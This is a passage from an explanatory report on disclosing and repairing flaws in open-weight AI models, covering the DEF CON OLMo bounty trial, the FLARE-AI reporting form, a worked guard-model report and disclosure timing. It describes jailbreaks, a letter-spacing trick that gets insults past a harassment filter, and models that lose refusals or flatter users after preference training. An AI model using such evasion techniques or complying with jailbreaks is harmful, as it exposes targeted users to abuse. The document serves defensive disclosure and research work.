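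It also makes the results hard to apply to anyone else's copy of OLMo. If a company ran OLMo with WildGuard and used fixed refusals, many of the attacks might no longer work. A company that ran OLMo alone would have less protection than the event's version. To find out which component caused each failure, somebody would have to rerun each reported prompt on OLMo alone, on WildGuard alone, and on the two together with a fixed refusal. Ai2 publishes both sets of weights, so all three tests are possible, but McGregor and colleagues don't report running them.

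Whether an answer was harmful often depended on who was asking. A request about a dangerous substance may come from a poisoner or a worried parent, and refusing the parent would be a mistake. Laws and taboos also differ between countries, so a picture of a religious figure may offend people in one country and be part of ordinary worship in another.

Judging some answers required expert knowledge. The panel could consult people with legal training, and it had to work out whether certain chemical formulas described illegal or dangerous substances. McGregor and colleagues think they could judge everything partly because the hackers had similar interests. A model with more varied users would attract reports about medicine, local customs and much else. The trial required submissions in English because it had too few adjudicators who read Japanese or Korean. This avoided part of the difficulty,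 but it excluded the kind of attack that had just won Shea-Blymyer a bounty. A developer that releases a model for use in many languages would have to find people who can judge reports in those languages.

### How much of the design the trial tested

The trial is reasonable evidence that outsiders can learn to write statistical flaw reports. With the panel's help, at least two people who began with single jailbreaks had produced systematic evidence by the end of the weekend. The trial also led to specific changes to a model card, unlike the 2023 contest.

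The trial was a much weaker test of the appeal process. Cattell and colleagues had proposed a panel independent of the developer, and AI Village's announcement had promised independent experts. But according to the vendor panel's advice to participants, appeals went to the event's organisers. One of them, Cattell, had helped to design the process and wanted to see whether it worked. Volunteers acted as ombudspeople and argued the participants' side with the vendor panel, and this may have prevented some disputes. Participants whose reports were rejected could also walk over to the table and argue, so they had less need of a formal appeal. McGregor and colleagues don't report how many people appealed or whether any appeal succeeded.

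The case study doesn't describe any automatic re-testing of accepted reports on later versions of OLMo. It predicts that the next versions will benefit from the reports but doesn't measure whether they do. The clause that brings common uses into scope had no effect in the trial, because the model card already claimed to support all of them.

No one measured whether the trial prevented harm. McGregor and colleagues argue that the new warning about legal advice makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the lawyers' mistake of citing invented cases. Their argument assumes that people read the model card before they use the model. To test the warning, researchers could give one group of users the old card and another the new one, then compare how many in each group ask for legal advice.

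Nobody has shown that other adjudicators would have made the same decisions. People who designed the process, ran the event and ruled on the reports helped write the case study. McGregor and colleagues published it in the proceedings of AAAI, a major AI conference, in April 2025, but peer reviewers don't normally re-judge the underlying reports. Farley, Shea-Blymyer and the government developer confirm much of the story as participants, but all three won money, which only about one in ten participants did.

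Outsiders could check some of this. AI Village's *Generative Red Team 2 Dataset*, which Dreadnode lists on Hugging Face with about 121,000 rows, contains the raw data from the event, including participants' requests to OLMo. Two new groups could separately grade a sample of the reports with the same rubric, if they can match the reports to the data. If the groups often disagreed, a participant's chance of a bounty would have depended heavily on who judged the report.

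The choice of participants and developer also limits what the trial can prove. Bias was one of the main reasons for using a broader term than "vulnerability", but most participants tried to get around the filter, so the trial provided little evidence on whether the process can handle bias. Before the event, AI Village knew of nobody who had tried paying bounties for reports of bias, and called this a very hard problem. Ai2 had volunteered and had helped to make claims that it expected people to disprove, whereas a company that has to defend its claims to customers may be much quicker to reject a report as out of scope.

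### Since 2024

No later trial of Coordinated Flaw Disclosure appears to have published results. Cattell argued in DEF CON's almanack that public red teaming of a model isn't possible while the documents describing what it should do are fragmented and the evaluations in them are inadequate. Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025) reported the organisers' call for a shared system for AI flaws, modelled on the CVE catalogue.

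AI Village planned to pursue this at DEF CON in 2025. Participants would get several models, each built for a different task and with its own card, and would win bounties by showing that the evaluations behind a card were incomplete or wrong. That would have tested the assumption that had misled the organisers in 2024. The announcement later carried a note that the event would run online "in about a month", and the note was still on AI Village's website in mid-2026.

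Other organisations have run far bigger contests of the older kind. Gray Swan (2025) and the UK AI Security Institute spent a month collecting attacks on 22 models that worked as agents. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to produce 44 kinds of harmful behaviour, succeeded about 62,000 times, or once in every 29 attempts, and shared $171,800 in prizes. That rate is useful for judging the risk from attackers who keep trying. But the organisers didn't ask anyone to show that a model had fallen short of its card, so a successful attack didn't necessarily give the developer a claim to correct.

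## What a report contains and who receives it

Participants at DEF CON had one model to attack, one place to submit reports and adjudicators in the same room. Someone who finds a flaw in an open-weight model at home has to work out what to write down and whom to tell, which even well-connected researchers find hard. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes an email that Barton-Cooper sent to xAI in October 2025 about a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of harmful request. The email included redacted screenshots of instructions for building a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automatic reply.

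### What the recipient needs

The recipient of a report will first try to reproduce the flaw. They need to know the exact model and version, the settings, the prompts, the outputs, and whether the reporter used a website, an API, another company's product or a downloaded copy. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that a name like "Claude" covers many versions, modes and products, but most reporting forms ask only for the name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

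The recipient then has to decide which reports to handle first. A failure rate helps if the reporter also gives the number of attempts, and so does a description of the impact. Longpre and colleagues ask separately about harm to individuals and harm to society, because academics pointed out that flattery may barely affect one user but still do serious damage across millions. Organisations that receive reports also said it was critical to know whether a flaw was already public or soon would be, but only two of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared included this question.

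With a closed model, the reporter can give a session number and the company can look up the conversation in its logs. The developer of an open-weight model has no such logs, so the report has to contain everything the developer needs to investigate the flaw.

The report should also include the model file's hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file. Identical files have the same hash even if their names differ, and changing a single weight changes the hash. A hash that matches the developer's therefore shows that the reporter has the developer's own release. If the hashes differ, they don't show how much has changed, so the reporter should describe any further training or compression and say where the copy came from.

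If the reporter ran a guard model alongside a chat model, the report should name the guard model and explain how the two worked together. Even the adjudicators at DEF CON didn't know this at first.

### A complete report

The user who found 36 misses among 300 harassing posts could be a moderator at a small South African social network that is thinking of adopting the guard model. Her full report might look like this:

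| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Version 1.2 of the guard model, from the company's own page, 3 October 2026 |
| File hash | Full hash attached; it matches the one on the company's page |
| Changes to the weights | No further training or compression. A compressed 8-bit copy from another uploader missed 41 of the same 300 posts |
| Access and settings | Own computer, default flagging threshold, the company's standard instructions, one run per post |
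| Other filters | None |
| Claim at issue | The model card's promise to flag at least 95% of harassing posts |
| Sample | A random 20,000 of September's public English posts by South African users of one network. Two moderators labelled them without seeing the model's output: 300 harassing, 19,500 harmless, 200 neither |
| Result | The model flagged 264 of the harassing posts (88%, with an interval of 84% to 91%) and 273 of the harmless ones (1.4%) |
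| Pattern | In 19 of the 36 missed posts, the insult has spaces or symbols inside it. As a check, the reporter took a random 50 of the posts that the model had caught and put spaces between the letters of each insult. The model then missed 43 |
| Impact | No known harm yet, because the network is still testing the model. Harassers could use the spacing trick on any network that relies on it |
| Already public? | No, and the reporter has told nobody else |
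| Attachments | All 20,000 posts with labels and outputs, the 50 altered posts, and the program that ran the test |
| Contact | Email address |

She found the problem in the compressed copy, then repeated the test on the original because the company's promise covers only the original. Without the second test, the company could have blamed whoever compressed the file. The result for harmless posts is also useful. It is below the card's 2% limit, so the company has a little room to lower the threshold.

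The company may dispute some of her labels, but her result would still refute the 95% claim unless the company showed that at least 15 of the 36 missed posts weren't harassment. A better objection might be that all the posts came from one network, whose users may not be typical.

The posts also name the people they target, so a report could spread the abuse further. She replaced the names with invented ones before sending anything, then ran the model again, because even a small change to a post can alter the result.

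At ten seconds a post, each moderator spent about 55 hours reading. Few people will do that much work for a company that doesn't employ them, so a reporting form also has to accept reports that take less work.

### Twelve reporting systems

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems while designing FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form. The 12 included forms run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, systems run by security organisations, and public databases of AI failures. Four accept reports only about the operator's own AI systems. Some accept only security problems, so they might turn away a report that a model failed to detect harassment.

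Three of the 12 allow anonymous reports, nine offer some way to make a report public, and eight share reports or coordinate with other organisations. The forms range from seven fields, for OpenAI's security reports, to 53, for ATLAS, the non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. OpenAI's form requires four answers, while the form for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, requires 18 to 20.

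The comparison counts a system from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, as having a form. But the paper's list describes it as a framework that some governments use internally, with no public form, so a member of the public could have used at most 11 of the 12.

Longpre and colleagues looked at most of the forms in the summer of 2025, so some details are out of date. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has since opened a channel for reporting jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement, and people who report a jailbreak may tell other affected companies.

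Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while people who receive reports wanted more detail. Academics were the largest group, with 14 experts. Another nine came from seven AI companies, including Meta and NVIDIA, but none of the companies was Chinese. This is a serious gap because Chinese companies develop many of the most capable open-weight models.

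### How FLARE-AI works

The form opens with three yes/no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two divide reports into real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards, and later questions depend on the answers. The moderator would answer no to the first and yes to the second, so FLARE-AI would presumably classify her report as a vulnerability, though it isn't one in the narrower security sense.

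If a reporter answers yes to the question about child sexual abuse material, the normal process stops. Possessing such images can be a crime, even for a tester who wants to report them, so the site doesn't accept the material and directs people to the appropriate authorities. This protects the reporter and the recipients, but the model's developer may never hear about the problem. Child safety experts suggested that reporters send a second report that names the model and the type of problem, without any images or prompts. Of the 12 systems in the survey, only the AI Incident Database gave any guidance on such cases.

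Other reports have six compulsory fields, and a thorough reporter can fill in up to 30. The paper's main text gives the figure of six, but an appendix gives six to eight, perhaps because some answers trigger further compulsory questions. The paper also lists an identifier for the reporter as required, although it describes contact details as optional and counts FLARE-AI as allowing anonymity.

The fields for reproduction steps, statistics, evidence files and whether the flaw is already public are optional, so someone could complete the form without giving a single prompt or failure rate. The paper's sample report, about the theft of part of two OpenAI models' weights, describes the problem's prevalence only as "uncommon". That might be enough for an attack that either works or doesn't, but the company behind the guard model couldn't use such a description to tell whether its 95% claim was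 wrong.

The finished report is a JSON-LD file. Every answer in it has a label, so a recipient's software can find the model's version or the type of harm without anybody reading the whole report. Some labels include links, for example from the model's name to its developer's page. FLARE-AI can convert the file into the formats that several security organisations and databases use.

The reporter can keep the file or choose recipients from a list, and the site suggests some based on the answers. When the site launched on 1 July 2026, it could deliver reports to only some of these recipients. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) called it a demo in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* and wrote that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from it. For the others, reporters got a file and a list of places to send it. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described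 the project as early-stage and dependent on AI companies choosing to take part. Its developers don't appear to have announced full delivery by early December.

Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI increases the number of useful reports or speeds up repairs. Security researchers tested early versions using flaws they had already found, which helped remove confusing terms and add missing options. Longpre and colleagues leave a comparison with existing systems for future work.

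### Why one flaw can concern many developers

The spacing trick may work on other guard models. A language model usually processes a common word as one or two tokens, but spaces between the letters can turn it into single-letter tokens that rarely appeared together in training. Any guard model trained mostly on normally spelled insults could have the same weakness. If the company built its model by further training an existing one, as Ai2 did with WildGuard, other products built on the same base are obvious ones to test.

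The moderator's report might interest the company, the base model's developer, the developers of other guard models and every network that uses a guard model. She knows about only a few of them. Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling in the forms to tell a dozen organisations about a flaw could take a day or more. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors. Confidentiality agreements can also make it unclear whether the reporter may tell those competitors.

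Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to take over this work. The moderator could send one report tagged with the guard model's name, its base model and "filter evasion". The centre's software would use the first two tags to find the companies responsible and the third to find other filter developers. Each could run the 50 altered posts on its own model and report whether the model had the same weakness. The centre would track the answers so that a developer who fixed the problem could share the fix with the others.

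Barton-Cooper and Gleave would give such a body more power. They want it to grade the severity of jailbreaks by a common standard, because developers now grade reports about their own models and have a reason to play them down. The body would also coordinate fixes and publication, pay people who report jailbreaks from a fund financed by AI companies, and publish statistics on how long each company takes to fix problems.

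Tags work less well once people have copied and changed a model. A program can match "version 1.2" to the company that released it, but it can't find renamed copies inside other products. Longpre and colleagues list flaws that spread through further training as future work for FLARE-AI. Until then, a coordination centre could contact known developers directly but would need public notices to reach everyone else.

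### Where her report might go

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has the most relevant experience, having coordinated the repair of software vulnerabilities since 1988. In a 2021 talk, *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*, its researchers considered what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers. In 2023 the university set up a separate team for AI security incidents.

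FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, the platform that CERT/CC uses to coordinate with software companies. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts from CERT/CC and the AI team will review these reports. If a report warrants it, they can contact the affected companies, issue a CVE number and publish a notice. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI team, said that somebody who spots a problem in one model is "not looking across all the vendors". CERT/CC might help with the spacing trick because it lets an attacker evade a filter, but CERT/CC would have less reason to take on a report that the model catches 88% of harassment instead of 95%.

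MITRE helps run the CVE catalogue and handles disputes over its numbers. Through ATLAS, it also collects methods people use to attack AI systems. The spacing trick is such a method, so ATLAS could describe it in general terms for developers who have never heard of this guard model.

The AI Incident Database collects cases that have appeared in the news, so it probably wouldn't include her finding until harassers used the trick and a journalist wrote about it. The AI Vulnerability Database, or AVID, suits her report better because it also covers ethical problems and poor performance. It sorts reports by the strength of their evidence. An "issue" is based on one or a few examples, while a "detection" is a measurement that a threshold or statistical test shows to be critical. Her result would probably count as a detection, since the whole interval lies below the promised 95%.

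Hugging Face hosts the files and can contact the people who uploaded them. Uploaders often name the model they started from, so the site could also warn the developers of many altered versions and put a notice where new users would see it. The site can't warn people who got their copy somewhere else. Its public discussion pages are a poor place to first report a dangerous flaw, because attackers can read them too.

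The US government also has a clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, for software vulnerabilities rather than flaws in AI models. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* describes a system that uses AI to help find and repair software vulnerabilities, and the executive order behind it, in the Federal Register (2026), also refers to such vulnerabilities. Gold Eagle would cover a buffer overflow that an AI model found in a bank's software, but not a guard model's failure to detect insults.

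A bill from June 2026 would cover her report. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would have NIST run a voluntary reporting programme and create a national database of AI flaws, or adapt an existing one. NIST could let a university or research institution maintain the database. The bill defines a flaw in almost the same words as Longpre and colleagues, including breaches of an "implicit policy". Members of the FLARE-AI group advised on the bill, according to Knight (2026) in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, so the similar wording isn't independent support for the definition.

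### Floods of reports

A simpler reporting process also makes it easier to send bad reports. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Reports Disrupt Bug Bounty Programs* (2026) describes how low-quality and invented reports written with generative AI overwhelmed the bug bounty company Bugcrowd and the software projects Curl and Nextcloud. Some organisations suspended their programmes. Rumman Chowdhury of the AI testing company Humane Intelligence told Knight that a system like FLARE-AI could be flooded with reports, many of them not serious.

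Automatic routing could make this worse. If one invented report goes to 12 organisations and each spends an hour on it, it wastes 12 hours of their time. Genuine reports can also pile up, because a hundred people may submit the same jailbreak with slightly different wording. Security researchers suggested that FLARE-AI look for reports with similar meaning, since a search for identical text would miss most of these duplicates.

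It makes more sense for recipients to check a report's evidence than to reject everything a machine wrote, because they would lose good reports as well. AI now finds real software vulnerabilities at a much higher rate than before, and a moderator who writes poor English might reasonably use a chatbot to explain her results.

Because the weights are open, a recipient's software could download the file, confirm the hash, run the 300 posts and reject the report if the model flagged many more than 264. This would stop most invented results before anyone had to read them. It wouldn't catch someone who had labelled 300 polite posts as harassment, so a person should also read a small random sample before starting a full review.

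Barton-Cooper and Gleave want their proposed clearinghouse to verify the identity of anyone who submits a report, which would discourage spam and make it harder for an attacker to pose as a researcher. But anonymity matters to employees who fear being fired and to testers who may have broken a company's terms. A system could accept anonymous reports if the recipient can reproduce the reported result, and ask for identification only when the claim can't be checked without trusting the person who made it.

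### A store of unrepaired flaws

A database of unfixed flaws would be valuable to attackers, because one break-in could give them working jailbreaks for dozens of models. Longpre and colleagues recognise this risk and say that FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally. A reporter can create a file and download it without leaving a copy on the server. Knight compares the site to Downdetector, which compiles users' reports of service failures, but FLARE-AI keeps no such public record by default.

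Without a central store, nobody can easily see that 30 people have reported the same flaw, or that a developer has ignored it for six months. The paper's technical appendix describes ways for recipients to search for reports and send status updates to reporters and coordinators. Somebody would have to keep the reports for that to work, and the organisations that receive them will certainly keep their own copies.

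FLARE-AI's design would limit the damage by giving incident databases only public information, while developers get the full technical details. This works for a jailbreak that depends on a long, carefully worded prompt, but it works badly for the guard model, because anyone who reads that spaces between letters defeat the filter knows how to defeat it. A public entry could omit the method and state only that version 1.2 catches fewer harassing posts than stated on its card, which would still help another network decide whether to use it.

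## Repair and publication once the weights are out

Suppose the guard model company accepts the moderator's report. Version 1.2 catches about 88% of harassing posts instead of the promised 95%, and putting spaces between the letters of an insult usually gets it past the model. The company can change what it publishes, but not the copies of version 1.2 that people have already downloaded.

### Who gets each repair

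The quickest repair is to the model card. Within an hour, the company could lower the promised catch rate from 95% to 85% and add a warning about spaced-out insults. Cattell and colleagues count redefining a model's purpose as a possible remedy, along with retraining. The DEF CON panel that McGregor and colleagues describe ruled only on changes to OLMo's documentation. A new card helps networks that are still choosing a guard model, but networks already running version 1.2 benefit only if somebody there rereads the card and acts on it. Lowering the promise also means that a later report of an 88% catch rate would no longer count as a flaw. The card should therefore show the earlier promise and the date it changed.

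The company could also repair the software around the model by adding a short program that closes the gaps between single letters before the guard model reads a post. Networks could install it in minutes and keep their adapted versions of the model. It wouldn't help networks that don't install it, and it wouldn't help with the 17 missed posts that had no spaces or symbols in the insult.

For a chat model, the equivalent is a better guard model in front of it. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 both on the developer's own hosting, with a filter switched on, and on another company's servers, using the official weights with no such filter. If Moonshot improved its filter, only users of its own hosting would benefit.

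Retraining the model and releasing it as version 1.3 is the most thorough repair, but each network has to download it. A network that trained version 1.2 further on its own moderators' labels would have to repeat that work, so it has a good reason to delay the upgrade. Others bought a product that contains the guard model and may not know they are running it.

Warning users therefore matters as much as the repair. The company could offer a mailing list for safety notices on the download page. It could also have the model's software check for a newer version at startup, although some users will run it offline or delete the check.

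Withdrawing a model has limited effect because other people can repost copies they have saved. Microsoft released VibeVoice-TTS, an open model that turns text into speech, on 25 August 2025. Eleven days later, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) announced that the company had removed the code after discovering uses "inconsistent with the stated intent". An outside developer had already saved the code and the weights. According to the description of that backup on PyPI (2025), a site for sharing Python software, Microsoft had deleted the larger version of the model from Hugging Face, and the developer reposted it there. About a year later, people could still download a version from the Hugging Face page *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*. The withdrawal may have deterred some casual users. Microsoft also restored the project page without the code, which gave it a place to post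 a warning.

### Keeping the report as a test

The moderator's labelled posts can become a regression test, the kind of repeated check that Cattell and colleagues want for every accepted report.

The test should include more than the 36 posts that version 1.2 missed, because version 1.3 might catch all of them and start missing others. The company could train on half of the 300 harassing posts and keep the other half for the test, along with thousands of the harmless ones. It should also write new altered posts with full stops or invisible characters inside the insults, in case the model has learned to catch only insults split by spaces.

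Even a small test can be informative if both versions are run on the same posts. Suppose version 1.2 missed 18 of 150 posts, and version 1.3 catches 15 of those but misses three that the old version caught. If the two versions were equally good, the 18 posts where they differ would split 15 to 3 or more unevenly less than 1% of the time, so the new version is almost certainly better. It catches 144 of the 150, or 96%, but the confidence interval runs from 92% to 98%, so the company would need a larger, fresh sample before promising 95% again.

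A repaired flaw can return because developers often build the next version from a newer base model that lacks the repair. The flaw is then fixed again only if the developer includes the same corrective examples and nothing else in the training outweighs them. A later stage of training can also undo the effects of an earlier one, as happened with Ai2's OLMo 2.

### Tracing a fault to the training data

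After a model has learned from example answers to follow instructions, many developers add a stage called preference training. The model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and becomes more likely to write the preferred kind. Developers often use hundreds of thousands of pairs, too many for anyone to read.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, reports that before this stage, OLMo 2 7B refused a request for a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it still refused the plain request but tended to comply with such requests if they included a formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words".

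To find the cause, the researchers collected 150 harmful requests that the model had refused before preference training but answered after it. They ran both answers to each request through the earlier model and recorded its internal activity as a list of numbers. They then subtracted the refusal's numbers from the harmful answer's and averaged the differences over the 150 requests to get a direction that represented the fault. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they subtracted the rejected answer's numbers from the preferred answer's, and they ranked the pairs by how closely this difference pointed in the fault's direction.

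They then changed the data, repeated the preference training and tested the result on 120 prompts from real conversations. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reduced harmful answers by 63%, with no loss in mathematics or instruction following. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on those pairs reduced harmful answers by 78% but slightly worsened mathematics performance. The training answers came from 20 other language models, and leaving out the four worst reduced harmful answers by 84%. The retraining makes this convincing, since the ranking alone would show only a resemblance. Ranking the pairs cost about $30 in computing once the researchers had worked out the direction.

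Goodfire suggests that many of the pairs were mislabelled, but whether they were depends on what Ai2 wanted. The five highest-ranked pairs consisted of crude comic fiction and a poem mocking a public figure's looks, and some developers would allow a model to write the poem.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, also mostly from Goodfire, tried to predict such faults before training. They used Dolci, the set of about 260,000 preference pairs behind Olmo 3. A tool called a sparse autoencoder split a model's internal activity into features, many of which match a recognisable concept, such as refusing. For each pair, the researchers calculated *u*, a measure of how much more a concept appeared in the preferred answer than in the rejected one. They grouped pairs with similar content and scored each group:

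Δ = (average *u* inside the group) − (average *u* outside it).

Subtracting the outside average is necessary because preferred answers may be longer, which would make many concepts look favoured everywhere. A large positive Δ predicts that training will strengthen the concept in answers of that kind.

The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the pairs and compared its answers before and after. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much different concepts changed, and 58% when the predictions were for particular kinds of prompt. The test prompts came from Dolci itself, so the method might predict less well on requests unlike the training data.

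The Dolci preference data contained many pairs of answers that rewarded the harmful one, often in response to requests presented as fiction. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) gives the example of a user who claims to be writing a thriller and asks about a character's illegally modified pistol. The model refused before preference training and complied afterward, while a model trained on corrected data refused. Bhalla and colleagues found that refusals of harmful requests weakened in the same way in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models also became less likely to refuse harmless requests, so a developer who checked only for needless refusals would have seen an improvement.

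The most reliable repair changed the reward, the score that training tries to increase:

*r*′ = *r* − *λs*,

where *r* is the original reward, *s* measures how strongly an answer expresses a concept, and *λ* sets the size of the correction. A positive *λ* discourages the concept and a negative one encourages it. Removing bad pairs can only stop a model from learning from them, whereas this method can make it refuse harmful requests more than the data would have taught it to. The models kept much of the general ability they had gained from preference training.

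The repairs worked much less well on narrow faults. After training on Dolci, Llama 3.1 8B praised people who sent it nonsensical physics theories and invented web links when asked for help with sensitive subjects. Of four such faults, only the invented links became significantly rarer, and they didn't disappear. Another fault, a tendency towards a peculiar kind of fan fiction, survived after the researchers removed matching pairs, probably because an earlier stage of training contained many more examples. A study on the Alignment Forum, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, found something similar in a small-scale training run of OLMo 3 7B. With refusal as the main exception, many behaviours reappeared even when the model trained only on narrow slices of the data, such as coding examples.

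So these methods work better for lost refusals than for most other faults. They might not help with the spacing trick if the guard model misses spaced-out insults because its training data contained hardly any. The company would then have to add examples, since there would be no bad ones to remove.

Ai2 (2026) points out that Goodfire could do this work because Ai2 publishes the individual pairs, the intermediate versions of its models and its training recipes. Most open-weight developers publish only the finished weights, so an outsider can show that such a model fails but can't trace the failure to the data. Goodfire sells software based on the method, so it has an interest in the method's success. Ai2 doesn't mention a corrected release of Olmo 3, and even if there were one, people who already run the model would have to download it to get the fix.

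### Changes after outside tests

It is hard to find clear public cases from 2025 or 2026 in which an outside report led an open-weight developer to change a language model or its card. Moonshot may have done so. On 23 July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities. TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot still released the weights. Three months later, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed hacking-related data from the training.

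According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the new model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these precautions. It still did better than its predecessor. Moonshot said it aimed not to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights, but the article doesn't connect the change to the July assessment. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, Britain's AISI found that the new model matched a leading closed model from June on three simulated networks. Removing the data made K3.1 Pro less dangerous than it would have been, but attackers can now download a better hacking tool than K3, which is also still available.

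### Copies that other people have changed

When an altered copy misbehaves, somebody should repeat the reported test on the original file. If the original also fails, its developer has a flaw to repair. If only the altered copy fails, whoever altered it is mainly responsible. The moderator's compressed copy missed 41 posts and the original missed 36. Assuming the 41 include the same 36, the developer is responsible for those 36 and the person who compressed the file is responsible for the other five, unless the developer had promised that the model would work as well after compression.

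The person responsible for a fault may not be able to repair every copy. Microsoft built VibeVoice on Qwen2.5, a model from Alibaba, and warns that VibeVoice "inherits any biases, errors, or omissions" from it. If Alibaba corrected Qwen2.5, VibeVoice would stay the same until Microsoft rebuilt it. Anyone who releases an altered model should therefore name the exact version they started from and say whether they will update their own model when that version is repaired.

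Someone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards is mainly at fault, but developers know that no current defence reliably prevents this. When deciding on a release, they therefore have to assume that some copies will not refuse any request.

Besides posting warnings, sites that store model files can mark a version as superseded and block uploads whose hash matches a withdrawn file, though changing one weight changes the hash and evades the block. Companies that run open models for paying customers can do more, because they can replace the model or add a filter for all their customers at once. Developers have some influence over these companies through the licence. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 places commercial obligations on firms that sell access to the model. A licence could also require these firms to install safety repairs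 within 30 days, though this would not affect anyone willing to ignore the licence.

### When to publish a flaw

Publishing the spacing trick would let every network defend against it but also teach every harasser to use it. People who find a software flaw usually tell the developer first and publish later, often after 90 days. Cattell and colleagues mention a Google paper that followed this custom when disclosing an attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI controls ChatGPT, so it could use the 90 days to repair the service for everyone.

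Delaying publication helps less when the developer can't replace old copies. Suppose 1,000 networks run the guard model, and 300 update in the 60 days after version 1.3 comes out. Publishing the trick after those 60 days exposes 700 networks instead of 1,000. If only 50 more update in the following 60 days, a second delay achieves little, and the other 650 still don't know why they should update. The repair may also reveal the trick, since anyone can read a program that closes up gaps between letters, or run both versions and see which posts get different results.

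The danger of publishing a jailbreak also depends on whose copy of the model an attacker wants to misuse. A jailbreak adds little for someone with their own copy of a chat model, who can already train away its refusals. Someone attacking a company's chatbot can't change its weights and may need the jailbreak. The spacing trick is an example of the second case, because harassers don't control the network's guard model. Publication therefore endangers the people who could install a repair, which is a good reason to warn as many of them as possible before publishing.

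Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, shows how an evaluator can turn such considerations into a rule. AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish such a policy. Transluce treats security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws differently. It defines security vulnerabilities more broadly than usual, including the most severe weaknesses in safeguards, such as jailbreaks that work on nearly any request. To qualify, a problem must be clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable, attackers must be able to do real harm with it soon, and a specific, feasible repair must exist. Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer because the developer is making a genuine effort.

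Behavioural flaws include flattery, deception, hate speech and most other problems with how a model responds. Transluce decides case by case whether to publish them and whether to tell the developer beforehand. It considers whether a repair is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. The case for publishing at once is strong if people could choose a safer product and attackers would learn little.

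Under this policy, both of the moderator's findings would probably be behavioural flaws. She could publish the 88% catch rate immediately, because it would help networks choose a guard model and be of almost no use to harassers. But she should tell the company about the spacing trick before publishing it, because harassers could use it the same day, and the company would probably make the easy repair within weeks. Transluce may also tell other developers and hosting companies about security vulnerabilities that could affect them. Doing the same for the spacing trick would be just as sensible, since it may work on other guard models.

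Transluce allows exceptions. It may hold back some attack prompts to check later whether a repair works. It may give no advance notice to developers who retaliate against researchers or don't offer them legal protection. It may also withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially for open-weight models that nobody can feasibly patch.

That last exception could leave the hardest cases without a deadline. Transluce lists a jailbreak that works on nearly any request as an example of a security vulnerability, but such a jailbreak arguably fails the requirement for a feasible repair if nobody can fix the copies already in use. The 60-day limit might then not apply, and Transluce could keep the details private indefinitely. Keeping them private may be right for instructions that would help someone make a biological weapon. For a jailbreak that works on thousands of companies' chatbots,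 Transluce could publish which versions are affected and how often they fail, but not the prompt, so those companies know to add a filter or change models.

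## Payment and legal protection for outside testers

The moderator and her colleague each spent about 55 hours labelling posts, and the guard model company didn't pay them. They took few legal risks, though, because they ran the model on their own computer. People who test a model through a company's service often have to break the company's rules to do so, and they can lose their accounts or be sued.

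### What can deter a tester

Safety testers may need to jailbreak a model or try to get it to write hate speech, which a typical usage policy forbids. The terms of service make the policy binding, so a company can close a tester's account or take legal action. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Suspensions without refunds can cost a tester hundreds of dollars, and blocks on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

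Two American laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or beyond what it authorised, and many violations are also crimes. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

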